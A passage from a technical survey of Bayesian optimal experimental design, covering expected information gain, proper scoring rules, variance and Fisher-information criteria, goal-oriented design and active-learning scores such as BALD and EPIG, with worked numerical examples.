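The paper also shows that expected information gain can be a poor guide to the typical outcome. Suppose θ has two equally likely values, and a reading is uniformly distributed between 0 and 3 under one value and between 1 and 4 under the other. The reading has a two-thirds chance of falling between 1 and 3, which leaves beliefs unchanged. Otherwise it identifies θ, so the expected gain is 0.333 bits. Learning only whether the reading exceeded 2 always changes beliefs, but the expected gain is just 0.082 bits.

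### Bernardo's argument

The general formula for expected utility requires a terminal action, which a scientist who only wants to know θ seems to lack. José Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* treats reporting a probability distribution q for θ as that action. The scientist then receives a score u(q, θ), which depends on her report and the true value of θ.

Bernardo first requires the score to be *strictly proper*, meaning that an experimenter gets the highest expected score only by reporting exactly what she believes. A score equal to q(θ), the probability she gave to the truth, fails this requirement. An inspector who is 90 per cent sure that the weld is sound would expect 0.82 from an honest report and 0.9 from claiming to be certain.

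Second, the score must be *local*. It may depend on the report only through q(θ), so how she spread the remaining probability over the false values does not affect it.

Any smooth score that meets both requirements has the form

u(q, θ) = A log q(θ) + B(θ)

where A is a positive constant and B is any function of θ. The reason is short when θ has a finite number of values. Write uᵢ(qᵢ) for the score when value i is true. She chooses q to maximise Σ pᵢuᵢ(qᵢ) while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, and at the maximum the quantity pᵢuᵢ′(qᵢ) must be the same for every i. Honesty is optimal, so pᵢuᵢ′(pᵢ) is the same for every i, whatever her beliefs p are. Now hold p₁ fixed and move probability from value 3 to value 2. The quantity for value 1 has not changed, so the quantity for value 2 cannot have changed either, although p₂ has. It must therefore be a constant, A. A function whose slope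 is A/p is A log p plus a constant.

With this score, the highest expected score she can achieve is −A times the entropy of her beliefs, plus the average of B. The experiment doesn't change the B term on average over its possible outcomes, so that term cancels. Her expected improvement is therefore A × EIG(ξ), and ranking experiments by EIG is the same as ranking them by expected utility.

The constant A can be ignored only if the experiments cost the same. Otherwise the experimenter has to decide what a bit of information is worth in money or time, and Loredo lists this conversion among the open problems.

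The argument also needs at least three values of θ, because with only two, fixing p₁ also fixes p₂. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) states the theorem with this condition. The weld problem has only two values, so every score is local, and proper scores other than the logarithmic score are available.

### What follows if the score need not be local

Properness alone is a weak requirement. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) explains that nearly any decision problem yields a proper score, which is the loss from the action that would be best if the reported distribution were correct. Locality is therefore the requirement that singles out the logarithmic score.

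Locality can be defended on the ground that only the true value of θ is real, so a reporter's score should not depend on how she divided probability among the false ones. A later blog post, also called *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, calls locality reasonable but harder to motivate than properness. Locality is a weakness when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the true decay rate is 2 per hour and two scientists each gave that value a probability of 0.3. One put the rest on 1.9 and 2.1, and the other put it on 10 and 20. Both get the same log score, although the second scientist's other values are much further from the truth.

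The log score also has no lower bound. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) repeats the economist Reinhard Selten's objections to this and to the score's excessive sensitivity to small changes in the reported probabilities. Reducing the probability given to the truth from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the score by 6.6 bits.

The best-known alternative is the *Brier score*, the sum of squared differences between the reported probabilities and the truth, counted as 1 for the true value and 0 for the others. With two values of θ, the same change from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 2. The Brier score is strictly proper but not local, and it can change the ranking of designs. In the four-state problem, tests A and B have the same value under the Brier score, 0.25, while A has the higher value under Shannon entropy. The Brier score does not reward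 near misses either, because it ignores the distance between values of θ. Someone who cares about distance needs a loss on estimates, such as squared error.

Another option is to relax locality slightly. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes scores that depend on the reported density in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the true value. The simplest is the *Hyvärinen score*, computed from the slope and curvature of the log density at that value. Prangle, Harbisher and Gillespie (2019), in *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations*, use it instead of the logarithm in Bernardo's framework. The resulting criterion is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix, averaged over the prior. It takes much less computation than EIG because it doesn't require a posterior.

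However, Prangle and colleagues themselves show that the criterion can choose bad designs. For a signal that decays from an unknown starting height at an unknown rate, with a prior concentrated near a height of 1 and a rate of 1 per hour, it puts every reading at time zero, when the signal carries no information about the rate. If the experimenter expresses the rate per minute instead, it puts every reading at about one hour. Neither design can separate the height from the rate. To fix this, they use a game in which an opponent picks the least favourable way of combining the parameters.

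There is no final agreement on what a measure of information should be. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, proposes only that it be a real number, equal zero when the outcome does not depend on θ, and respect Blackwell's ordering. EIG meets these conditions, as do many other measures. They can rank two experiments differently only when Blackwell's ordering leaves the pair unranked.

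### What stays true of the gain

EIG is never negative because Shannon entropy is concave. It is zero only if the outcome and θ are independent, so any experiment that could change her beliefs has a positive score, even if it has no value for her decision.

Expected gains also add up over successive measurements. Suppose she takes a second X-ray, whose errors are independent of the first's. If the first was clean, the second adds nothing. If the first showed a line, she is at even odds, and the second has an expected gain of 0.739 bits. The first shows a line with probability 0.2, so before either is taken, the second is expected to add 0.2 × 0.739 = 0.148 bits to the first's 0.269, for a total of 0.417 bits. *Changes in Utility as Information* proves that this additivity holds for the expected gain in any achievable utility, although Lindley had presented it as a distinctive property of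 Shannon's measure.

Expected information gain (EIG) does not change under a one-to-one relabeling of the parameter, such as replacing a decay rate with a lifetime. Relabeling can change the entropy of a continuous parameter, but it changes the prior entropy and the expected posterior entropy by the same amount, and EIG is the difference between them.

Variance, unlike expected information gain (EIG), depends on how the unknown is parametrized. Suppose a rate is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 per hour. One perfect test separates 1 from the other two values, and another separates 3 from the other two. Both have an EIG of 0.918 bits and leave the same expected variance in the rate. But the second test leaves nine times as much expected variance in the lifetime (1/rate), because lifetimes of 1 hour and half an hour are much further apart than lifetimes of a half and a third. An experimenter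 who uses variance must therefore decide whether she cares about the rate or the lifetime. With EIG she need not, but confusing neighbouring values then counts as much as confusing distant ones.

### Sampling where the prediction is least certain

Expected information gain can be written as predictive entropy minus noise entropy. If the noise simply adds to the signal and has the same distribution wherever the experimenter measures, the noise entropy is the same for every design. She can then ignore it and choose the design with the most uncertain outcome. Statisticians call this *maximum entropy sampling*, and Loredo describes it as learning the most "by sampling where we know the least". It saves one layer of integration.

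He tried it on simulated data for a planet that makes its star move back and forth every 800 days. Ten evenly spaced measurements of the star's velocity left the orbit rather uncertain. The expected information was highest at day 1925, and a single measurement on that day more than halved the uncertainty about the period. It also shrank the product of the standard deviations of the three orbital parameters by a factor of 5.8. The next two measurements shrank it by factors of 3.9 and 1.8.

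Maximum entropy sampling fails when some designs are noisier than others. Suppose the inspector can either X-ray the weld or toss a fair coin. The toss has a predictive entropy of 1 bit, against 0.722 bits for the X-ray, so the rule selects the toss. But the outcome of the toss doesn't depend on the weld, so its noise entropy is also 1 bit and its expected information gain is zero.

Real measurements can have the same problem. Loredo's exception is a count of random events, such as photons reaching a detector, where the noise grows with the signal. Houlsby and colleagues point out that in classification, maximum entropy sampling can keep choosing examples near the boundary between two classes, where the labels are close to random.

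*Synbols* (2020) measured the effect with computer-generated images of printed characters. In one version, a tenth of the images had no character, so their labels could only be guessed. An algorithm that chose images by predictive entropy made 68 per cent of its queries on these images, compared with 4 per cent for one that used mutual information. When the researchers instead randomised a tenth of the labels across all images, predictive entropy did not fail in this way, as the theory predicts, because the noise was then about the same everywhere. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the two criteria performed about equally well, so the noise term matters only if the noise varies between candidates.

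### Information as a default

Bernardo's argument applies to a scientist whose work ends when she reports her beliefs. Houlsby and colleagues instead consider a person who does not know the loss in advance, or who wants to do well under many different losses. For that person, the log score stands in for decisions she cannot yet list.

When θ has two values, the connection is exact. Suppose the inspector has to keep or scrap the weld, where keeping a cracked one costs 1 − c and scrapping a sound one costs c. She should scrap it when the probability of a crack exceeds c. Let V_c(ξ) be the value of an experiment for this decision. Then, in bits,

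EIG(ξ) = (1 / ln 2) ∫ V_c(ξ) / (c(1 − c)) dc, with c running from 0 to 1

Expected information gain is thus a weighted total of the experiment's values for every possible balance of costs. The X-ray has value whenever c is below 0.5 and none otherwise. If scrapping a sound weld costs 1 and keeping a cracked one costs 10, one X-ray cuts her expected loss from 0.9 to 0.1.

However, the weights are smallest for equal costs and grow without limit as the costs become more unequal. The Brier score instead weights every c equally. An inspector who knows roughly what the two errors cost can do better than with either set of weights by choosing her own for the plausible values of c.

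A measurement can also have positive expected information gain (EIG) when it helps the decision only in combination with later measurements. If both errors are equally bad, with a loss of 1, one X-ray is worth nothing, but two are worth 0.089, nearly all of the 0.1 that perfect information would be worth. Someone who chose each measurement by its immediate value for the decision would never take the first X-ray, while someone who used EIG would.

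An objection to using information gain as the utility is that much of the information an experiment can provide may be useless. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. An experimenter wants to predict an unknown function between 0 and 1. The function is drawn from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Values at nearby points are strongly correlated, and the correlation vanishes with distance. She takes readings at 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Each reading provides about 0.5 bits, so she gains about 5 bits about the function but almost none about its values between 0 and 1. If she takes more readings, spaced further apart, the total information grows without limit while the information about that interval shrinks to zero.

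They found the same problem in practice. When BALD chose from larger pools of unlabelled examples, the classifier's accuracy fell, because larger pools contain more unusual examples, whose labels are informative about the model's parameters but help little with ordinary cases. In *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024), BALD sometimes did worse than choosing examples at random. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) is less critical and concludes that choosing examples for their information about the parameters still often works better than choosing at random.

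These failures come from models whose parameters have no meaning of their own, such as neural networks, which have many redundant parameters. In other models, the parameter is what the scientist set out to learn, such as the decay rate of a signal or the period of a planet. EIG about the parameters is a sensible default for models like these but a risky one for models like neural networks. The formula applies equally well to a prediction or any other quantity of interest, so an experimenter who can say what she wants to predict can often avoid the objection by replacing θ with that quantity.

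Information gain is not enough as a utility if the experimenter cares about the outcomes themselves. *Active Inference with People* (2026) distinguishes experiments that aim at knowledge from those that look for the treatment with the best results. A doctor who chose treatments by information gain alone would keep giving patients an apparently inferior drug as long as its effect was the most uncertain.

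## Variance criteria and classical optimal design

Information gain does not depend on how far apart the possible values of θ are. Distance matters when an experimenter must report a single estimate a and her loss grows with its distance from the true value. Under squared-error loss, her best estimate is the posterior mean and her expected loss is the posterior variance, because E[(θ − a)²] = Var(θ) + (E[θ] − a)². The best design therefore minimizes the posterior variance averaged over possible outcomes.

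With several unknowns, the loss becomes (θ − a)ᵀW(θ − a), where the matrix W weights the errors. Let C be the posterior covariance matrix, with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The expected loss is tr(WC), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

### Linear models with Gaussian noise

In one large family of models the averaging over outcomes is unnecessary. Suppose the readings depend linearly on the unknowns,

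y = Gθ + noise

where each row of G gives the effect of the unknowns on one reading. The design fixes G, and perhaps also the noise covariance R. Let the noise and the prior both be Gaussian, with mean m and covariance C₀ for the prior. By Bayes' rule, the log of the posterior is, up to a constant,

−½ (y − Gθ)ᵀR⁻¹(y − Gθ) − ½ (θ − m)ᵀC₀⁻¹(θ − m)

This is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is Gaussian too. The terms that contain θ twice add up to −½ θᵀ(GᵀR⁻¹G + C₀⁻¹)θ. In a Gaussian with covariance C the same terms are −½ θᵀC⁻¹θ, so

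C = (GᵀR⁻¹G + C₀⁻¹)⁻¹

The inverse of a covariance is a *precision*, and the formula adds the precision of the data to the precision of the prior to give the posterior precision. The readings y do not appear in the formula, so the experimenter knows before measuring anything how uncertain she will be afterward.

To rank designs, she still has to reduce C to one number. Huan and colleagues trace the practice of naming these criteria by letter to a 1958 paper by Kiefer. The *A-criterion* minimises the trace of C, which is the expected squared error when every weight is 1. The *D-criterion* minimises the determinant, which sets the volume of the ellipsoid that holds, say, 95 per cent of the posterior probability. The *E-criterion* minimises the largest eigenvalue, which is the variance along the ellipsoid's longest axis.

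The D-criterion is the same as maximum information gain in this model. The entropy of a Gaussian with k dimensions and covariance C is ½ ln((2πe)ᵏ det C) nats. Every outcome leads to the same C, so the expected posterior entropy is the entropy of any one posterior, and

EIG(ξ) = ½ ln( det C₀ / det C )

Since C₀ is the same for every design, the design with the smallest det C has the largest gain.

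Chaloner and Verdinelli could find no utility function that leads to the E-criterion. Expected utility averages over what is unknown, whereas the E-criterion minimises the largest variance among all weighted combinations of the parameters whose weight vectors have a given length. Tarek describes it as insurance. An experimenter who cares about one combination would minimise its variance. If she doesn't know which combination will matter, the E-criterion keeps the variance as small as possible in the worst case.

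The classical versions of these criteria leave out the prior precision C₀⁻¹. This matters little with many readings but can matter a great deal with few. Chaloner and Verdinelli consider a trial that compares several new treatments with a control. With four new treatments and little prior knowledge, the A-criterion assigns a third of the patients to the control and a sixth to each new treatment. If earlier trials have measured the control's effect much more precisely than the new treatments' effects, the Bayesian A-criterion may assign the control no patients. Chaloner and Verdinelli expect some experimenters to object that this is not even an experiment, and the design does depend completely on the old control data being valid for the new patients.

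### Two measurements that the criteria rank differently

A technician has time for one measurement on a kiln. Her prior variance is 4 square degrees for the thermostat's error and 1 square centimetre for the thickness of the lining. The thermometer has a noise variance of 4, so it would cut the variance of the thermostat's error to 1/(1/4 + 1/4) = 2. The thickness gauge has a noise variance of 0.25, so it would cut the variance of the lining's thickness to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

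| Measurement | Variances afterwards | Sum (A) | Largest (E) | Product (D) | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 and 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Thermometer | 2 and 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.347 |
| Gauge | 4 and 0.2 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.805 |

The thermometer halves the larger variance, from 4 to 2, and the gauge divides the smaller one by five, from 1 to 0.2. The thermometer is the better choice by the A-criterion, because it reduces the total variance more, and by the E-criterion, because it reduces the largest variance. The gauge is the better choice by the D-criterion, because it reduces the product of the variances more.

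Now she records the thickness in millimetres instead of centimetres. Its value becomes ten times larger and its variance a hundred times larger, so the gauge reduces the variance by 80, from 100 to 20. The gauge is now best on all three criteria, although nothing about the kiln has changed. The gauge's information gain is still ½ ln 5 = 0.805 nats, because the change of unit multiplies det C₀ and det C by the same factor.

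The A-criterion went wrong because it added square degrees to square centimetres. The weights in W convert one into the other. If a squared error of one square centimetre matters to her more than 2.5 times as much as one of one square degree, the gauge is the better choice, and otherwise the thermometer is. If she switches to millimetres, she must divide the weight on thickness by 100 to keep the same ranking. The D-criterion needs no such weights, but it also cannot use them when she knows them.

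Helin, Marzouk and Rojo-Garcia (2025), in *Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria*, describe a related problem in imaging, where each pixel is an unknown. The information gain grows without limit as the variance of any one pixel approaches zero, so in the extreme case maximizing it could lead to a design that reconstructs one pixel perfectly and leaves the others very uncertain. In the kiln, a gauge that cut the thickness variance from 0.2 to 0.0002 would add another 3.45 nats of information but reduce the squared error by less than 0.2.

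### Fisher information in nonlinear models

The matrix GᵀR⁻¹G, the precision that the data contribute, is a special case of the *Fisher information*. For a single parameter, the definition is

F(θ, ξ) = E_y[ ( d/dθ log p(y | θ, ξ) )² ]

where y is drawn from the likelihood at that same θ. F is large if a small change in θ would make the typical outcome noticeably more or less probable. With several parameters the derivative becomes a vector, its gradient g, and F is the average of the matrix ggᵀ. After many readings the inverse of F is approximately the covariance of the best-fitting estimate, and this is why classical criteria use it.

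If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance σ², the Fisher information F from one reading is the squared slope of the signal with respect to θ, divided by σ². This slope is the same for every θ if the signal is linear in θ. Otherwise it varies with θ, so the quality of a design depends on θ, which the experiment is meant to estimate.

For the decaying signal e^(−θt), the slope with respect to θ is −t·e^(−θt), so

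F(θ, t) = t² e^(−2θt) / σ²

Setting the derivative of the information with respect to t to zero gives t = 1/θ, the one-lifetime rule. An experimenter who plans for a rate of 1 per hour therefore takes her reading at one hour. If the rate is really 3 per hour, her reading gives information e⁻⁶/σ², which is 16.5 per cent of the e⁻²/(9σ²) she would have obtained at 20 minutes. If she instead plans for 3 and the rate is 1, she obtains 42 per cent of the attainable information.

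### Planning without knowing the rate

The oldest remedy, which Chaloner and Verdinelli credit to Chernoff, is to put a best guess for θ into F and optimise as if it were true. Statisticians call the result a *locally optimal* design. As data come in, the experimenter can re-estimate θ and plan again.

The experimenter can also plan for the worst case by choosing the design whose lowest score over all candidate values of θ is highest. Huan and colleagues note that this usually leads to a difficult optimisation. This approach also does not account for how probable the worst case is.

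A third remedy is to average a criterion over the prior, and the choice of what to average matters. Chaloner and Verdinelli average log det F or, to allow for the prior's own precision, log det(F + C₀⁻¹). They derive these criteria by treating each possible posterior as Gaussian, so that its entropy depends only on a log determinant. For squared error, the same approximation leads to an average of the inverse of F. Finally, the experimenter can avoid F and compute the expected information gain or the expected posterior variance directly from the posteriors.

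The remedies give different answers even in a small problem. Suppose the rate is 1 or 3 per hour with equal probability, and she takes one reading with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the measurement time each remedy gives, the share of the attainable Fisher information she gets under each rate, and her chance of naming the wrong rate afterwards.

| Rule | Time (hours) | Share kept if rate is 1 | Share kept if rate is 3 | Chance of naming the wrong rate |
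|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a rate of 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 16% | 5.6% |
| Guess the prior mean, 2 | 0.50 | 68% | 83% | 2.8% |
| Worst case | 0.33 | 42% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Average F | 0.96 | 100% | 19% | 5.1% |
| Average log F | 0.50 | 68% | 83% | 2.8% |
| Average 1/F | 0.38 | 50% | 98% | 3.4% |
| Full posterior | 0.55 | 74% | 74% | 2.7% |

F is much larger for a slow decay than for a fast one, so the slow rate dominates the average of F and the fast rate dominates the average of 1/F. The average of log F gives equal weight to equal proportional losses, and its optimum lies between the other two. Here that optimum is one over the mean rate, whatever the shape of the prior, so it agrees with the guess of 2.

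With only two candidate rates, the best reading time for every loss is again when the predicted signals are furthest apart, here 0.55 hours. For squared error, the Fisher approximation gave 0.38 hours. It is inaccurate here because Fisher information describes only small changes in θ, and the two candidates are far apart. If the prior were spread smoothly from 1 to 3 and the reading were very precise, the information gain would peak at 0.50 hours, as the average of log F does.

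Bosch and Plenio rely on this kind of approximation for their sampling schedules. They replace each posterior with a Gaussian and ignore the effect of noise on its width. Both errors shrink as the number of samples or the signal strength grows. *Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) argues for using the full information gain in harder cases, because many Fisher-based criteria require F to be invertible, which it may not be when the data barely constrain some parameter.

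Posteriors with several peaks cause a different problem, because entropy and variance can rank their uncertainty in opposite orders. Tarek's example is a posterior with two narrow, equally tall peaks on either side of zero. If the peaks move from ±1 to ±2 while their width shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the entropy falls by 2.3 nats but the variance rises from about 1 to 4.

Averaging over the prior also changes the number of design points. In the Minnesota laboratory that measured a drug's lethal dose in mice, a locally optimal design would use two doses, with half the animals at each. Chaloner and Verdinelli built a prior from the laboratory's 54 earlier estimates and minimised the approximate variance of the lethal dose, averaged over that prior. The best design had four doses, or five with a flatter prior over the same range, because no pair of doses works well for every plausible batch. The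 extra doses also let the experimenter check the shape of the dose-response curve, which is impossible with only two.

The gain over the laboratory's routine of six equally spaced doses depended on the prior. The routine's approximate variance was 1.52 times the best achievable under the narrower prior, but only 1.13 times under the flatter one. Chaloner and Verdinelli concluded that the routine may already have been close to optimal.

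### Classical criteria as changes of belief

Tarek (2026) gives the classical criteria a shared interpretation, in which an experiment is good if it is likely to move the experimenter's beliefs far from the prior. The criteria differ in how they measure that distance. The argument assumes a Gaussian prior and N independent observations. As N grows, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting estimate, with covariance F⁻¹/N, and the part of the distance that depends on the design becomes a function of F.

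With the Kullback–Leibler divergence that defines information gain, this part is ½ log det F, which gives the D-criterion. Tarek obtains the A-criterion from the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This derivation is less secure because it replaces a matrix square root with a linear approximation. Helin and colleagues show that without the approximation, the Wasserstein criterion for a linear Gaussian model sums prior-weighted standard deviations instead of variances. The difference remains as observations are added, since the standard deviations shrink as 1/√N and the variances as 1/N. For a fixed prior, the standard deviations therefore determine the ranking of designs when N is large.

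The Wasserstein criterion also depends on the units. For the kiln, its value is 2.34 for the thermometer and 1.11 for the gauge, but the gauge's value becomes 111 when thickness is measured in millimetres.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and reversing it to average over the prior gives a third criterion, the trace of F weighted by the prior covariance. On Tarek's reading, if the data determine one combination of the parameters very precisely, nearly every value that was plausible beforehand becomes extremely improbable, so the reversed divergence is very large even if the data give no information about the other combinations.

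### The trace of the Fisher information

The trace can also be justified without large samples. Overstall (2020), in *Properties of Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments*, examines a utility that Walker proposed in 2016. It is the squared length of the gradient of the log posterior, minus the same quantity for the log prior, both at the true θ. Concentrated beliefs have steep log densities, so the difference measures how much more concentrated the beliefs have become.

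To find the utility's expected value, we start from the gradient of the log posterior, which is the gradient of the log likelihood plus that of the log prior. Squaring this sum and averaging over outcomes removes the cross term, because the gradient of the log likelihood averages to zero at the true θ. The prior's own term cancels, leaving the average squared length of the log likelihood's gradient, which is the trace of F averaged over the prior. The averaged trace is therefore an exact expected utility, the one Prangle and colleagues derived from the Hyvärinen score.

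Maximizing the trace of the Fisher information matrix F can produce a design that cannot identify the parameters, even in a simple model. Suppose an experimenter fits a straight line, y = β₀ + β₁x, to ten readings with noise variance 1, each taken anywhere between x = 0 and x = 1. The trace of F is 10 + Σx², summed over the readings, and it reaches its maximum of 20 when every reading is at x = 1. Those readings can estimate only the sum β₀ + β₁, not the intercept and slope separately, so the determinant of F is zero. The D-optimal design, which maximizes the determinant, puts five readings at each end and has a trace of 15 and a determinant of 25.

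Overstall proves that in linear models of this kind the trace criterion places every reading at whichever end of the interval is further from zero. The design therefore depends on where the experimenter puts the origin. If she measures x from the other end, so that it runs from −1 to 0, all ten readings move to the opposite end of the same physical range. If the interval is symmetric about zero, the two ends tie, and five readings at each end score the same as ten at one. In a model with an intercept and a squared term, the readings then can't separate those two coefficients however she breaks the ties, because x² is the same at both ends.

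Overstall regards the defect as harmless if the experimenter's aim is Fisher information gain and she analyses the data with a proper prior, since she will still have a posterior. He advises caution when the criterion is used by default, especially if a non-Bayesian analysis might follow. However, a prior does little to help someone who wants to estimate the line. With independent priors of variance 1 on the intercept and slope, ten readings at x = 1 leave each with a posterior variance of 0.52. Five readings at each end leave 0.15 for the intercept and 0.27 for the slope, and gain 1.86 nats of information instead of 1.52.

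The same thing happens in the theophylline model for horses. Chaloner and Verdinelli report a prior-averaged design for estimating when the drug's concentration peaks, with blood samples at five times between 15 minutes and 25 hours. Using the same prior and a limit of 24 hours, Overstall found that the trace criterion places every sample at hour 24.

In the game that Prangle and colleagues use to repair the criterion, the opponent may recombine the parameters but not merely shrink their scale. The experimenter's best design then maximises the determinant of the prior-averaged F. On the straight line, ten readings at one end now score zero and the even split scores 25. But with only one unknown, the opponent has nothing to recombine, so the criterion is still the average of F. In the decay problem it still puts the reading at 0.96 hours, where the chance of naming the wrong rate is nearly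 twice what it is at 0.55 hours.

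## Designing for a particular prediction or decision

Information gain about θ, the posterior covariance and the Fisher criteria all measure what an experiment reveals about every model parameter. Often the experimenter cares about only one parameter, or one number that the parameters determine. She can replace θ with that quantity, Z, and choose the design expected to be most informative about it.

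Designing for a particular prediction can reverse the ranking of two tests. In the four-state problem, test A, which separates states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4, yields 1 bit of information about θ, while test B, which separates state 1 from the rest, yields 0.811 bits. If the goal is instead to learn Z, the answer to "is θ state 1?", then B is better. The initial uncertainty about Z is 0.811 bits, and B removes all of it. Test A leaves even odds on Z half the time and certainty otherwise, so 0.5 bits remain on average and A removes only 0.311 bits.

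In general, the expected information gain about Z is

EIG_Z(ξ) = I(Z; Y | ξ) = E[ log ( p(z | y, ξ) / p(z) ) ] = E[ log ( p(y | z, ξ) / p(y | ξ) ) ]

where I(Z; Y | ξ) is the mutual information between Z and the outcome, and the averages run over y and z together. Huan and colleagues note that Bernardo's 1979 paper was originally about this quantity.

An experiment can never be more informative about Z than about θ, because it provides information about Z only through θ. It is equally informative about the two exactly when its outcome would tell someone who already knew Z nothing more about θ (Cheng, Huan and Pan, 2026, *Variational Goal-Oriented Optimal Experimental Design for Mixed-Distribution Quantities of Interest*). Test B meets this condition, so it yields 0.811 bits about each.

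A test can give information about Z without improving a decision that depends on Z. Test A yields 0.311 bits about whether θ is state 1, but it has zero value to someone who only has to answer that question.

### Nuisance parameters and rival models

A *nuisance parameter* affects the readings but does not interest the experimenter. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) describes the aim in such cases as finding observations that are informative about the parameter of interest whatever the nuisance parameter is. If θ₁ is the parameter of interest and θ₂ the nuisance, she averages θ₂ out of the likelihood:

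p(y | θ₁, ξ) = ∫ p(y | θ₁, θ₂, ξ) p(θ₂ | θ₁) dθ₂

Suppose a chemist wants to know the weight of a sample, and her prior for it has a variance of 4 square milligrams. One balance has a noise variance of 0.25, but its zero point is off by an unknown amount, which also has a prior variance of 4. Another balance has no offset and a noise variance of 2. A reading from the precise balance provides 1.75 nats about the weight and the offset together, while a reading from the coarse one provides 0.55 nats about the weight. But one reading from the precise balance cannot separate the weight from the offset, so the offset acts as extra noise. That reading provides only ½ ln(8.25 / 4.25) = 0.33 nats about the weight, so she should use the coarse balance.

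Z can also indicate which of several models is true. The experimenter gives each model m a prior probability, treats the models' own parameters as nuisance parameters, and picks the design with the largest expected information gain about m.

A signal might, for example, fade exponentially, as e^(−t), or hyperbolically, as 1/(1 + t), with t in hours. If both laws are equally likely and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, the best time for one reading is 2.5 hours, when the two predicted signals are furthest apart. The experimenter then names the wrong law 15 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a reading at one hour. If she knew the law and wanted to measure a rate close to 1 per hour, one hour would be the best time under either law. If she knows neither the law nor the rate, she learns little about the law from one reading, because a change of rate under one law can imitate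 the other. Huan and colleagues point out that the method assumes one of the listed models is true.

### Where to put a sensor

Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, show by simulation how much the best measurement can depend on the quantity of interest. A contaminant leaks from an unknown point, equally likely to be anywhere in a square with sides of length 1, and a strengthening flow carries it towards the top right. One sensor measures the concentration at time 0.05. If the goal is to locate the source, the best sensor positions form a ring of radius about 0.2 around the centre of the square, shifted slightly towards the top right.

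They then looked for the sensor position that gives the best prediction of the concentration at time 0.2 near one of the corners. The best position moved towards whichever corner they chose. For the top-right corner, the good positions stretched out along the flow, because a sensor upstream can detect what will arrive later. Huan and colleagues use this example in their survey to show how much the two kinds of design can differ. *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) likewise finds that a design for learning the parameters and one for predicting at a single location use different sensors.

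When Zhong and colleagues chose sensor positions to predict how much contaminant would cross the right-hand edge of the square, the best pairs lay along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, rather than beside that edge as one might expect.

### Why information about Z is harder to compute

To compute the information about θ, the experimenter needs the predictive density p(y | ξ), which she can estimate by averaging the likelihood over draws from the prior. To compute the information about Z, she also needs p(y | z, ξ) or p(z | y, ξ). The density p(y | z, ξ) averages the likelihood over all values of θ that produce the same z, a set that rarely has a simple formula. The posterior density p(z | y, ξ) rarely has one either, so she usually has to estimate it from samples.

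Zhong and colleagues simulate 1,000 outcomes of each design and draw 1,000 samples from each resulting posterior. They run every sample through the prediction model and smooth the values of z into a density. Too little smoothing makes the posterior look sharper than it is and overstates the gain, while too much understates the gain.

Smoothing can change which design ranks first. In one of their test problems, θ lies between 0 and 1, and Z is a bell-shaped function of θ that peaks at 0.3. They report that a design setting of 1 yields the most information about θ and a setting of 0.2 the most about Z. But every θ above 0.6 has its own value of Z, so the information about θ and about Z should be equal there. For a true θ of 0.9, their estimates at setting 1 are 3.89 nats about θ and only 2.11 about Z. Below 0.6, two values of θ share each Z, but a measurement at either setting nearly always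 distinguishes them, so the information about Z is lower than the information about θ by about the same amount at both settings. In an exact calculation, setting 1 therefore remains better for Z too, by about 0.13 nats. Smoothing treats nearby values of Z as the same, which may be what a user wants, but then she should state how close counts as the same.

The reversal in the sensor study has a better basis. Many source positions give the same concentration at a corner, and a sensor near that corner groups the positions in much the same way.

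Smoothing fails if Z can take one exact value with positive probability. Cheng and colleagues want to predict the fraction of time that a ship in random waves rolls beyond a safe angle, and for some parameter values that fraction is exactly zero. A smooth density gives zero probability to any single point, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the smooth density is infinite, however many samples the experimenter draws. Cheng and colleagues therefore model the probability of zero separately from the distribution of the positive values.

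### Information about parameters and about predictions

In machine learning, the design is often an input x whose label y the experimenter pays to obtain, such as a photograph that a person must classify. The BALD score of x is its expected information gain about the model's parameters:

BALD(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E_θ[ H[p(y | x, θ)] ]

But the purpose of such a model is usually to predict. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG, which is the information that the label provides about the label y* of another input x*:

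EPIG(x) = E[ H[p(y* | x*)] − H[p(y* | x*, x, y)] ]

The average is over y and x*, where x* comes from the distribution of inputs the model will have to handle. BALD contains no such distribution, so an experimenter using it cannot specify which inputs matter.

Suppose a Gaussian process has variance 1 everywhere, its values at x and x′ have correlation e^(−(x − x′)²), and each reading has noise variance 1. Before any data, BALD gives every x the same score, 0.5 bits. If the only target is the label at 0, the EPIG score is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the reading and the target label, both noisy. A reading at 0 scores 0.21 bits, one at a distance of 1 scores 0.025, and one at a distance of 2 scores 0.00006. As in the linear Gaussian models, the remaining uncertainty does not depend on the value of the reading, and *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and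 Active Learning* (2025) uses this fact to simplify the formula.

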